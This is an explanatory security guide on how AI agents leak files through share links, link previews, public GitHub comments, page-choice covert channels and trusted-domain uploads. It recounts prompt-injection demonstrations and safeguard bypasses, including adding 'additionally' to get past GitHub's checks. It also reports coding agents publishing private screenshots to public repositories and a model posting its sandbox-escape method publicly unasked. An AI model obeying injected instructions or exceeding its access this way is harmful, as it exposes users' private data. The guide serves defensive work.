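When someone posts a link in a chat app, the app often fetches the page to show its title and a picture. If an agent posts an address on an attacker's server with a stolen link in a parameter, the app's request for the preview sends the stolen link to the attacker. Nobody has to click the address or even open the message. The app usually makes this request within seconds, so the one-hour limit on pre-authenticated links is much less useful here than it is with images.

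A preview of the stolen link on its own is less serious, because the chat app contacts the storage provider, not the attacker's server.

Rehberger warned about link previews in August 2024, in Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* ("unfurling" is Slack's term for previewing). Slack previewed links by default, including those that apps posted. An app's developer could turn previews off for each message with two settings, one for links and one for media. Willison wrote at the time that he hadn't thought of previews as a way for data to leak before.

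In February 2026 PromptArmor set up a public website where people could test their own combination of agent and chat app. The site logged which apps fetched previews and what data came with the request, as PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains. One of the exposed agents was OpenClaw, which people can instruct through ordinary messaging apps. It was vulnerable on Telegram with the default configuration, although its owner could turn previews off by changing one line in a file. Rankiteo's *Telegram, Microsoft and Slack* gives the results for several other combinations:

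| Chat app | Agent | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | Copilot Studio | Vulnerable, with the most reports |
| Discord | OpenClaw | Vulnerable |
| Slack | Cursor's Slackbot | Vulnerable |
| Telegram | OpenClaw | Vulnerable by default |
| Slack | Claude | Less vulnerable |
| WhatsApp | OpenClaw | Less vulnerable |

Slack and OpenClaw each had both good and bad results, so a deployer can't infer much from the name of the app or agent alone. The settings for each combination of app and agent matter. The number of reports is a poor guide to risk, because visitors chose what to test and reported the results themselves. Teams may have had the most reports partly because many people tried it.

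Slack fetches previews from its own servers, and Rehberger's web log recorded the visitor as Slackbot. A company that monitors its own network wouldn't see the request.

### Public comments and GitLost

An attacker doesn't need a server if the agent can post somewhere public. In July 2026 the security firm Noma demonstrated this on GitHub with an attack it called GitLost, described in SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

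GitHub's Agentic Workflows let an AI agent handle routine work in a code repository. Noma's test workflow started whenever GitHub assigned an issue (a bug report or request) to someone. The agent read the issue and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. In a public repository, Noma opened an issue that was written as a request from a sales executive and included instructions to the agent. The agent fetched the README, the file that normally introduces a project, from one private and one public repository and posted both in a comment that anyone could read.

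GitHub had safeguards against this, but Noma got past them by adding the word "additionally" to the instructions. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a reader who found this the most interesting detail because only the framing of the request changed.

Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a similar attack from May 2025, in which Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner used an issue in a public repository to get private information out of an agent connected to GitHub.

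GitLost leaked the text of a file. An agent with the same permissions and a way to create links could instead post a comment containing a link, and that one line could expose a whole folder. Other people could also find the link before anyone deleted it.

Noma recommended limiting what agents can read and what they can post publicly. It also proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub had not added the warning when the attack became public. The finance agent needs its GitHub token only to read report templates, so the simplest precaution is to check whether the token can write to any public repository.

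### How much each route can carry

The HTTP standard recommends that software support web addresses of at least 8,000 bytes, so a parameter has room for a complete signed URL. An image address can hold just as much. A GitHub comment can hold tens of thousands of characters.

OpenAI has tried to block this kind of leak in ChatGPT. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the agent loads an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. If the agent adds a stolen link to an address, the resulting address is new, so ChatGPT either looks for another site or asks the user before loading it.

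An agent can still leak information by choosing which existing pages to visit. If an attacker can see which of *k* pages the agent picks, each choice carries

log₂ *k* bits

If an attacker has 64 pages, the agent's choice of which one to visit conveys 6 bits, as much as one character of a web token. The attacker can assign one page to each possible character, and the agent can then spell out a 128-bit token in 22 visits. With 4,096 pages, each visit conveys 12 bits, so 11 visits are enough.

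Researchers have made this work with letters and digits. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack on ChatGPT that used a separate fixed address for each character. Radware reported a 100% success rate to OpenAI, which fixed the flaw in December 2025. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes a similar attack by Ayush Paul. Claude could open only addresses that came from the user, search results or pages it had already fetched, so Paul built a site that led it from link to link, letter by letter, until it had spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links in pages it fetches.

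OpenAI's crawler rule doesn't prevent this either. Embrace The Red points out that a large website or blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, one for each letter and digit. Rehberger suggests making the attack harder by blocking repeat visits to the same address within a session.

A long signed URL is much harder to send in this way. The attacker may be able to guess the storage provider's address, the bucket and the file name, but not the rest. For an S3 link signed with a permanent key, the agent has to convey:

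- the 256-bit signature, in 43 visits
- the 20-character key ID, in up to 20 visits
- the signing time, in about 3 visits if the attacker knows it to within three days.

That comes to about 66 visits. A link signed with temporary credentials, like those on the finance agent's virtual machine, also includes a session token. If the session token is 800 characters long, the total rises to about 866.

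| Route | Share link with a 128-bit token | S3 link, permanent key | S3 link, temporary credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter in a web address | 1 request | 1 request | 1 request |
| Image address | 1 image | 1 image | 1 image |
| Public comment | 1 comment | 1 comment | 1 comment |
| Choice among 64 pages | 22 visits | About 66 visits | About 866 visits |

These figures assume that every visit conveys the right character. One mistake anywhere in the signature or session token makes the link useless. If the agent gets each visit right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect copy is

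- 0.99²² ≈ 80% for the short token
- 0.99⁶⁶ ≈ 52% for the permanent-key link
- 0.99⁸⁶⁶ ≈ 0.02% for the temporary link.

An attacker could correct the errors by having the agent repeat the message, but the link may expire in the meantime, and hundreds of odd page visits are easier to notice. So a restriction like OpenAI's probably protects long temporary links fairly well. It protects a share link with a short token much less, and that link may also keep working until someone revokes it.

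Agents also reveal information through the pages they choose, even when nobody has told them to spell out data that way. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave agents a choice of pages on different topics and guessed each agent's task from the pages it chose. The guesses were right 93.8% of the time with four pages and 50% of the time with 16. Existing defences made little difference to the full attack, since the agent never sent any private text. This could expose what a user is researching, but it wouldn't expose a token, because the characters in a token don't affect which page suits the task.

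### How often this happens outside tests

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed public case of criminals using an AI agent to steal files through a bearer URL. Every attack described above was a researcher's demonstration. Cato says it knows of no real attacks that used the ReLeak flaws.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that the attacks are rare. When a thief opens a stolen link, the storage service receives a valid request. A company that doesn't log or review such requests may never discover the theft. Even with logs, it couldn't identify who opened a Microsoft "Anyone" link.

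Some published accounts make the attacks sound more common than the evidence supports. The headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". An AI-generated summary in OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) states that data theft "had already occurred" before OpenAI's fix. Radware's own report describes tests and a disclosure to OpenAI, but no victims. Anyone who counts incidents from headlines or databases should check the original reports.

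Demonstrations show that an attack is possible on a particular product at a particular time. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed, because researchers choose the setup, can rewrite their instructions until they work, and seldom publish the failures. PromptArmor's five successes in five trials would still happen about one time in 20 if the true success rate were 55%. Adversa, a firm that published an attack on the Grok chatbot, gave no success rate until The Hacker News (2026) asked, when it said the attack had succeeded in 40% of 20 attempts.

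Generic attacks can succeed far less often. As a baseline for their own method, Liang and colleagues adapted a standard set of malicious instructions that told agents to send private data to an attacker. Across four agents, each tested with three recent models, these instructions worked only 0.38% of the time. PromptArmor wrote its instructions for one product and hid them in a skill, which an agent is supposed to follow. A serious attacker would probably do the same, so 0.38% is too low an estimate for a targeted attack, though five out of five is too high for a random malicious email.

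The firms that publish these attacks also sell protection against them, which gives them a reason to pick alarming examples. The findings are still worth taking seriously, because the service that handles OpenAI's vulnerability reports reproduced Radware's attack, and Microsoft patched all three of Cato's. Nobody can use these results to calculate a given company's yearly probability of theft, but a deployer can rank the routes by how little an attacker needs. For the finance agent, the web request from the shell and the public GitHub comment come first, because neither depends on anyone opening a message.

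## Checking what becomes public without an attack

An agent can make private files public without being attacked, because publishing them is sometimes the easiest way to finish a task. Such accidents are also better documented than thefts. The attacks on Copilot Cowork and GitHub's workflows were demonstrations, but security firms have found real companies' records that agents and their users left publicly accessible.

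A deployer needs to know whether the agent will publish private material on its own initiative. If it creates links that are supposed to be secret, the deployer also needs to know whether strangers could find them.

### Agents that publish to finish a task

Programmers usually review each other's changes before adding them to a product. On GitHub they do this in a pull request, a page that shows the proposed change and lets colleagues comment. If the change affects how a screen looks, reviewers often want before-and-after screenshots.

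In September 2026 the security firm Glow reported that coding agents had been posting such screenshots publicly. Glow's *PixelLeak* counts over 13,000 internal images in more than 900 public repositories, from developers at over 300 organisations, including a frontier AI lab and several Fortune 500 companies.

GitHub hosts images for pull requests, but people had to attach them through the website. Coding agents mostly use GitHub's command-line tool, which had no way to upload an image. The developers had asked for screenshots, so the agents put them in a public repository and linked to them from the pull request.

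Glow reproduced this in its laboratory with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model Claude Opus 5:

1. A developer asked the agent to change the colour of a header in a Minesweeper game and to show the result. The game's repository was private and was supposed to contain only one file.
2. The agent worked out that GitHub fetches images for a pull request without logging in, so reviewers would see a broken image if the file was in a private repository.
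3. It decided that the only way to show the screenshots and keep the repository to one file was to store them somewhere else. "So I created a new public repo," it explained.

In the reasoning that Glow quotes, the agent considered whether the reviewers could see the images but never whether anyone else could. It knew that the repository was private, and treated this as a technical obstacle to displaying the images. It was also wrong to think it had no other way to share the screenshots, because it could have left them on the developer's computer and asked the developer to attach them.

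The agent's links pointed to one saved version of the images. Git, the system GitHub is built on, keeps old versions, so deleting the images in a later version would not have broken the links.

The finance agent could easily end up in the same position. Suppose it puts charts in its weekly email and stores the image files in SharePoint. The managers' mail programs can't log in to SharePoint, so the charts don't appear, and a manager asks the agent to fix them. The agent could put the charts in a public GitHub repository or create signed links to copies in S3. Either fix would make the charts appear, and the manager would have no reason to ask how the agent did it.

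### How the workaround spread

At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill to use on every development ticket. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

Around a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code review. At several large organisations, the developer's agent found the tool and started using it. A review at launch would miss skills and tools that an agent picks up later, so deployers need to check for them periodically.

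Companies also had trouble seeing the leaks. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, an agent on a developer's laptop created a repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots that included a utility company's billing records. The manufacturer's security team didn't notice, and the images were still online when Glow contacted it.

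All of these figures come from Glow, which sells security software for the computers that agents run on. Glow doesn't say how many pull requests agents handled without publishing anything, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. A few heavy users may also account for much of the total, since the software vendor alone contributed about 8% of the images. The laboratory run shows that an agent can find the workaround by itself, without gitshot or a skill file, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen.

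GitHub may have since fixed the original problem. Pipeline Mag's *PixelLeak* (2026), a weak source because it is AI-generated, reports that the command-line tool now has an option for attaching images. But agents whose skill files contain the old workaround may keep using it.

AI companies have seen similar behaviour in their own models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an early version that put internal technical material in a public GitHub gist, which its user had not intended. In another episode, a researcher asked the model to break out of a closed test environment and send a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. A missing upload feature can't explain the second case, because the model had already finished the task.

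### A secret in the hostname

A link can become public even if the agent sends it only to the right person. The security firm Claroc showed this in October 2026 with Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in the first of two studies it called GhostShares.

When someone shared a Muse conversation, Muse created a page with its own hostname, the part of a web address that identifies the server. The hostname contained the conversation's title and a random identifier. One of Claroc's invented examples starts with "home-sale-budget-9f21c8a3". The real identifiers were long enough to resist guessing, according to TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026), but Claroc didn't have to guess them:

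1. When a recipient opened the link, their browser had to look up the hostname in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates hostnames into the numerical addresses of servers.
2. Some companies run sensors that record the answers to these lookups. They keep the records in searchable archives known as passive DNS, which security teams use to investigate phishing and other attacks.
3. Claroc searched a commercial archive for every hostname under Muse's domain.
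4. Each result included the title and the identifier, which was all Claroc needed to rebuild the link and open the page.

Claroc's researchers had expected the links to be hard to find, but "it took one query," they wrote in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026). After filtering out unrelated scanning, they had more than 6,800 links.

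Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages, and most were unremarkable. Others included a small business's loan application, a marketing company's revenue review for its chief executive, and notes for a confidential call about a job at an AI lab. The researchers didn't contact the people involved, so they don't know which pages someone had meant to make public. They found no sign of misuse, but couldn't tell whether anyone else had found the links first.

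Claroc told Meta on 8 October and published its findings ten days later. Meta paused the sharing feature after press enquiries. In *Meta Muse*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that Claroc then retried 40 links that had worked before, and none opened. However, the titles are still in the DNS archives, and a title with a company's name and the words "loan application" reveals information about the company even if the page is gone.

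Putting user content on separate hostnames protects users' pages from each other, because browsers stop a script on one hostname from reading pages on another. A service can use a random string in the hostname for this protection and put a different, secret one in the path, the part of the address after the hostname. Encryption hides the path from anyone watching the network, and DNS never receives it.

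Where the secret sits in the URL also affects whether it leaks through the Referer header. In 2014 Dropbox had to disable some share links because, when a reader clicked a link in a shared document to another website, that website could receive the document's share link in the header. Since about 2020, the main browsers have by default sent other sites only the hostname, which protects a secret in the path. To protect a secret in the hostname, as in Muse, the service would have to turn the header off.

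| Where the secret sits | Can it appear in DNS archives? | Do browsers send it to other sites in the Referer header? | Does the service's own server receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostname | Yes | Yes, by default | Yes |
| Path, or the parameters after it | No | Not by default, but a site can choose a looser setting | Yes |
| Fragment, after the # sign | No | No | No, unless a script on the page sends it |

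The table covers only what happens when someone opens the link in a browser. Anyone who copies the complete address into a public page reveals the secret, whichever part of the address contains it.

### Search engines and public scanners

Search engines find most pages by following links from other pages. A share link that someone posts on a public forum can therefore appear in search results, along with the private conversation or file it opens.

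ChatGPT's shared conversations appeared in Google partly because users could tick a box, when sharing a conversation, to make it discoverable by search engines. Many apparently ticked it without understanding what it did. In July 2025 the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of these conversations in Google's results, some with personal details, and OpenAI removed the option within days. The next month, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, whose users had only pressed the share button. Shared Claude conversations appeared in Google in July 2026, through links that someone had posted publicly, according to Cornelißen.

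Services often try to prevent this with robots.txt, a file that lists pages search engines shouldn't fetch. Muse had such a file, but it doesn't restrict access, and it had no effect on the DNS archives. According to Google's guidance for website owners, the address of a page blocked this way can still appear in search results if another site links to it. A better method is to put a "noindex" instruction on the page itself, which tells search engines to leave the page out of results. Google has to fetch the page to read this instruction, so it may not work if the service also blocks the page in robots.txt.

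Public link scanners can expose share links. Someone who is suspicious of a link can submit it to urlscan.io, which opens the page and saves a screenshot, the page's content and the full address. Anyone can search public scans, and revoking the link doesn't remove the saved copies. Claroc found more than 75 saved Muse pages on urlscan.io.

Security tools sometimes submit links automatically. In *urlscan.io's SOAR Spot* (2022), the security firm Positive Security found shared documents, password-reset pages and invoices among the public scans. The firm traced many of them to companies' own security tools, which had submitted links from incoming email and left the results public.

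This could affect the finance agent even if it makes no mistake. Suppose it emails the auditor an "anyone with the link" address, and the auditor's firm has a mail filter that sends unfamiliar links to a public scanner. The scanner could publish the address and a picture of the page before the auditor reads the message. The company that runs the agent doesn't control that filter and probably doesn't know it exists.

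### Links short enough to guess

Link shorteners replace a long address with a short one that redirects to it. If the long address is a bearer URL, the short one is a bearer URL too, and usually has a much weaker secret.

Martin Georgiev and Vitaly Shmatikov measured the danger in *Gone in Six Characters* (2016). Microsoft's OneDrive was then offering short links that ran on the shortening service Bitly. Many Bitly addresses ended in six characters, each a digit or an upper- or lower-case letter, which gives

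62⁶ ≈ 57 billion

possible endings, or about 36 bits. The researchers tried 100 million of them at random. About 42% led somewhere, and 19,524 led to OneDrive files or folders. That is one OneDrive link for every 5,100 guesses or so.

An attacker who doesn't care whose files they get needs, on average, about

possible strings ÷ live links

guesses to find the first one. A service therefore becomes easier to attack as more people use it, unless it makes its links longer.

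When the researchers found one shared OneDrive file, they could often find others shared by the same person, because the full addresses followed a pattern and they could change parts of one to reach another. About 7% of the folders they found this way let strangers add or change files. An attacker could have put malicious files in these folders, and OneDrive would have automatically copied them to the owner's computer.

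Google Maps links had a similar problem, with endings of only five characters. The researchers found driving directions to clinics and addiction treatment centres, some starting from what looked like people's homes. Google responded by lengthening new endings to 11 or 12 characters. Microsoft removed the shortening option from OneDrive in 2016, but existing links still worked.

A deployer still has reason to check for shorteners, because agents tidy up text. An S3 link signed with temporary credentials can run to more than a thousand characters, which looks messy in an email. An agent with web access might well shorten it without accounting for the short version being easier to guess. Anyone who guessed the ending of the short link could then open the file without having to guess the 256-bit signature. The expiry would still limit the exposure, since the short link stops opening the file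 when the long one expires.

### Apps that are open by default

Claroc's second GhostShares study, from November 2026, looked at apps people had built with Grok, the chatbot from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI). Grok's Build mode can turn a written request into a working web app and publish it from the same chat (Popular AI, *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers*, 2026).

Of the 37,571 live apps Claroc tested, 35,578 (94.7%) opened without a login. Most were harmless, such as games and calculators. *Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Claroc's estimates that about one app in ten had internal or personal data and that about 2% were severe or critical cases. Claroc also estimated from a sample that 650 to 800 apps contained private data. That range probably refers to the severe or critical cases, because 2% of 35,578 is about 710.

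The exposed material included:

- a list of more than 3,500 employees of a hospital group
- a briefing from an intensive care unit, with a patient's laboratory results
- a time-tracking app with 18 accounts, whose passwords were readable in the page's code.

Employees of SpaceXSI and its social network X had built 24 of the open apps. One contained an advertising proposal from X to a US federal agency, marked confidential. If employees of the company that makes the product can make this mistake, training ordinary users may not help much.

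Grok's apps are private until someone publishes them. The publishing menu then offers "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you". In Claroc's paid account, "Anyone with the link" was already selected. SpaceXSI disputed Claroc's conclusions about the publishing process and took the 24 internal apps offline, according to Radar Digital's *Grok* (2026).

The 94.7% doesn't settle that dispute. People who publish a game want others to play it, so many would have chosen "Anyone with the link" whatever the default was. Measuring the default's effect would require comparing accounts with different options preselected. Claroc also reported the default setting from one account, and other types of account may have a different one. The confidential apps are better evidence that the menu misled people, since it's hard to see why a hospital would want its staff list open to strangers.

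Other app builders have the same problem. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible items made with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. This is close to Claroc's 2%, but Red Access's "sensitive" may not mean the same thing as Claroc's "severe".

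The default matters even more for an agent than for a person. A person sees the menu, but an agent may publish through a tool call that doesn't mention the audience. If the finance agent builds a small dashboard for the managers on a hosting service that makes new apps public, the agent may never come across a reason to change the setting.

### The 38-terabyte link

The best-known leak through a cloud storage link began when Microsoft researchers shared AI models for image recognition. The project's public GitHub page included a link for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The security firm Wiz describes the leak in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* (2023).

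The link was an account SAS, a signed link that can cover a whole Azure storage account. The researchers meant to share only the models, but the link gave access to everything in the account, including 38 terabytes of private data. The private data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages.

The link also let visitors change and delete files. An attacker could have replaced the models with versions that ran malicious code on the computer of anyone who loaded them.

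| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | The link first appears on GitHub, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021 |
| 6 October 2021 | Someone extends the expiry date to October 2051 |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz finds the link and reports it |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft disables it |

The first expiry date would have limited the exposure to less than 15 months, but the exposure lasted almost three years. Someone extended the link one day after that date, presumably because the download had stopped working and they wanted to fix it quickly. An expiry date prompts someone to look at a link again, but that person may only want it to work and may choose a new date 30 years away.

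Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed, and that its scanning system had detected this link on GitHub but wrongly marked it as a false alarm. Download links are expected in a public project, so a scanner has to check what a link opens to tell whether it is dangerous.

The researchers deliberately put the link on a public page, so the leak required no guessing or hidden channel. They meant to make the models public but didn't realize the link also opened other data. No AI agent was involved, but an agent that can read the storage account's key could create the same kind of link if asked to make a few files available for download.

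### Looking for what is already public

Before checking new links, a deployer should look for material that the company's agents have already exposed. Glow recommends starting with the personal GitHub accounts of people who contribute to the company's private repositories, including those who have left. Some images won't appear in a repository's file list because the agent attached them to a release (a packaged version of the software) or put them in a gist. Automated scanners can miss them too, since most search for text and can't read a password in a screenshot.

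The search should also cover the other services the company's agents publish to. Claroc suggests looking up these services' domains in passive DNS archives and on urlscan.io. The DNS search works well for services that put an identifier in the hostname, as Muse did, but is little use when the identifier is in the path. The deployer can find some of the remaining pages by restricting an ordinary web search to the service's domain.

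If the search finds something, the company should delete every copy it can and replace any password or key that a stranger could have read. In the European Union, it may also have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach involving personal data, so it makes sense to involve the data protection officer before starting the search.

### The exposure checklist

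The deployer should make some links of each type the agent can create, using harmless test files, and check them as follows.

1. **Where is the secret?** Create several links and see which part of the address changes. It shouldn't be in the hostname. Check as well that the address doesn't include the file's title or a customer's name.
2. **How random is it?** Multiply the number of changing characters by the bits that each can carry, which is about 6 for letters and digits. This gives only an upper limit, because a badly designed generator can produce predictable strings that look random. If the result is well under the 120 bits that Tennison recommends, treat the link as guessable. If it is higher, ask the vendor how the service generates the string. Then check whether the agent or any other program shortens the link before sending it.
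3. **Who can open it by default?** Have the agent create a link without specifying an audience, using the account it will have in normal use. Open the link in a browser with no login. Repeat the test if the company changes its subscription.
4. **When does it expire?** Find out what happens if the agent doesn't give a date, what the latest possible date is, and who can extend it. Try a test link again after its expiry. Check what the link opens at the same time, since a long life does more harm if the link covers a whole storage account.
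5. **Can search engines and scanners pick it up?** Look for a noindex instruction on the page, and don't rely on robots.txt. Ask the security team whether the company's mail filter submits links to outside scanners, and whether it keeps the results private.

The checklist applies to links, so it wouldn't have caught PixelLeak, where the agents put files in repositories that anyone could browse. To test for this, the deployer can give the agent a task that it can't complete by private means, such as showing a chart to someone whose mail program can't load it. A safe agent reports the problem or asks for help. The test is most informative if the instructions don't mention confidentiality, because a manager who wants the charts fixed probably won't mention it either.

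The finance agent's links do fairly well on the first two checks. Both the SharePoint and S3 links carry their secrets after the hostname, and the S3 signature is far too long to guess. The SharePoint link does worse on the next two checks, because an "Anyone" link may be the organisation's default and may have no expiry date. The S3 link lasts about six hours at most, so it will probably have expired before a search engine opens it, but a public scanner that opens it within minutes could save the file's contents.

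## Choosing network controls and knowing what they miss

A company can limit which computers its agent contacts. This works well if the agent tries to upload a finance folder to a stranger's server, but much less well if it shares a link to the folder with an outsider. The agent gets the link from a service it has to use anyway, and the outsider downloads the files from that same service.

Network limits are still necessary even though models have become better at refusing planted instructions. Willison reports that none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode, where software approves routine actions for the user. He wants independent confirmation, and zero successes in 720 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

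Refusal is also less likely when the instructions come from the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Claude sent out the employee's AWS credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and connections available to the agent would have stopped the leak.

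### How the main controls work

An egress allowlist names the domains an agent may contact. The agent's traffic goes through a proxy, a program that passes requests on to the internet, and a firewall blocks every other way out. When the agent opens an encrypted connection, the proxy checks the hostname against the list. Encryption hides the exact page, the account and the content from the proxy.

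An inspecting proxy decrypts each request from the agent, applies the company's rules, and sends the request on over a second encrypted connection. It can enforce a rule such as "read from GitHub, but don't post there". The company installs its own certificate on the agent's machine so that the agent's programs accept the proxy as if it were the real site. Programs that accept only the real site's certificate stop working, and anyone who breaks into the proxy can read the passwords and tokens that pass through it.

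A sandbox can run an agent's commands without internet access. Claude Code's sandbox blocks the network by default but lets commands read files and write in the project folder. Anthropic says this cut permission prompts by 84%. The block must also cover DNS, because a program can leak a stolen token by looking up a hostname that contains it. The lookup can reach whoever runs that domain's name server, and a 22-character token fits in a single lookup.

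The sandbox may cover only part of the agent. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, code runs in a virtual machine, but the agent's main program and its local connectors run outside it. A shell can therefore be offline while the email tool works normally. Isolation also prevents the security team's software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine.

Any of these controls can have bugs. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Code's sandbox once allowed all traffic under a setting meant to block it, a flaw Anthropic fixed in November 2025. It's worth trying a forbidden address to test the block before relying on it.

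### Following the finance folder out

Suppose the finance agent's allowlist has only the services it needs: Microsoft Graph (for SharePoint and email), S3, GitHub and the model provider. The agent reads an invoice with hidden instructions to share the folder.

1. **Creation:** The agent asks Graph for an "Anyone" link. The request is small and goes to a permitted hostname.
2. **Delivery:** The agent emails the link to the attacker, also through Graph.
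3. **Redemption:** The attacker opens the link, and SharePoint sends 4 GB to the attacker's computer.

The proxy's log shows two short exchanges with Graph, much like those in a normal week. A limit on upload size wouldn't help, because the 4 GB never crosses the company's network. If the agent signs links to the S3 copy instead, it can create them without a connection, and the email may be the only evidence.

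An inspecting proxy can block requests to create "Anyone" links. Its rule should also block requests that don't specify an audience, since the organisation's default may be "Anyone". The rule also has to cover Graph's batch requests, which combine several calls and put their addresses in the body, so checking only the outer address would miss them.

Pre-authenticated download links are harder to keep from the agent. The proxy can delete them from file details, but Graph also redirects requests for a file's contents to such a link. The proxy would have to follow the redirect itself and return only the file.

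The proxy could also scan outgoing email for links. An intact S3 link is easy to recognise because its signature field has a fixed name. But an attacker can tell the agent to split or encode the link, and a bare 22-character token looks like any other identifier. Scanning is probably more useful against accidental leaks than against theft.

Taking the shell offline closes the S3 route only if the AWS credentials also stay out of the sandbox. Otherwise the agent could still sign a link and pass the text to its email tool. On an Amazon virtual machine, programs fetch the role's credentials from an internal address, so the sandbox must block that address too. With the shell offline and no credentials inside, something outside the sandbox would have to copy in the spreadsheets before each run. These controls don't stop the SharePoint connector from creating share links.

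### Permitted domains that attackers can use too

Microsoft, Amazon and GitHub each host many companies' accounts on shared hostnames. An attacker can open an account on one of these multi-tenant domains. If an allowlist permits the domain, the agent can reach the attacker's account too.

Claude can run code in a sandbox, and the default network setting, "Package managers only", was supposed to let it install software and little else. In October 2025, Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* showed that the setting also allowed access to Anthropic's API. The API's Files function uploads files to whichever account owns the key in the request, so code in the sandbox could send data to an attacker's account by using the attacker's key.

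Rehberger hid instructions and his own API key in a document. When a user asked Claude to analyse the document, Claude saved the user's last conversation to a file and used Rehberger's key to upload it to his account. The attack worked on his first try, but Claude then kept refusing the instructions until he mixed in harmless code. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, but acknowledged five days later that closing it was a mistake.

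In January 2026 PromptArmor used the same route to get files out of Claude Cowork. In March the security firm Oasis reported that it also worked in an ordinary Claude.ai session with no connectors. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes how Oasis combined it with two other flaws. A link could open Claude with a prompt already filled in, including instructions the user couldn't see. Claude's website would also redirect visitors to any address. Google checks advertisements by hostname, so an attacker could buy an ad that displayed Claude's real domain and led to the prefilled prompt. Once the user pressed Enter, Claude searched past conversations for sensitive information and uploaded what it found.

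According to Rehberger, each upload could hold up to 30 MB. Sending the 4 GB finance folder would therefore take at least 134 uploads, but uploading one text file with a share link would expose the whole folder.

Anthropic's fix for Cowork, which it described in May 2026, is an inspecting proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy passes a request to Anthropic's API only if the request carries the token issued to that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch another address for the agent. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. Oasis reported, in an account last updated in late May, that Anthropic had fixed the hidden-prompt flaw in Claude.ai and was still addressing the other two flaws.

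Anthropic now advises treating an allowlist entry as permission to use every function at that domain. That standard is demanding for a service as large as Microsoft Graph, where one hostname handles files, email, calendars and sharing.

AgentFlayer, a demonstration from August 2025, shows the same weakness in a rule about images. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on ChatGPT when it was connected to a user's Google Drive:

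1. The user uploaded a document with invisible instructions and asked for a summary.
2. ChatGPT searched the user's Drive for API keys and put them in the parameters of an image address.
3. Before displaying an image, ChatGPT checked whether its address was safe. It rejected the researchers' first server but accepted images on Azure's blob storage.
4. ChatGPT displayed the image. The researchers had rented the Azure storage and turned on request logging, so the keys appeared in their log.

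The image was harmless and Azure is a legitimate service, but the researchers controlled an Azure account and could have collected a share link the same way. TechSpot reports that OpenAI has since added mitigations, and Embrace The Red reports that the image check became stricter around August 2025.

Willison has collected other cases in which a trusted domain failed:

| Product | What it trusted | How data could leave | Response |
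|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman, an email app | Images from Google's documents domain | Google Forms is on the same domain and saves data sent in an address | Superhuman issued a fix |
| Salesforce's Agentforce | A domain whose registration had expired | Researchers registered the domain and read its server log | Salesforce corrected the list and restricted the links its agent can produce |
| Google's Antigravity, a coding tool | A site for recording web requests | An attacker could open a page there and read the incoming data | Google listed data theft by this kind of attack as a known issue it was working on |

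A deployer reviewing an allowlist can check, for each domain, whether strangers can open accounts there, whether an account holder can store or log what the agent sends, and who owns the domain now. A permitted site may also redirect the agent somewhere else, so the proxy should check every address in a chain of redirects against the allowlist.

### Checking the account as well as the domain

A tenant restriction limits which organisations' accounts a program can use on a shared service. In Microsoft 365, a tenant is one organisation's area, with its own users and files. The company's proxy adds a header naming the permitted tenants to sign-in requests, and Microsoft's login service refuses sign-ins to any others. The proxy has to decrypt the sign-in traffic to add the header. Google Workspace and Slack accept similar headers.

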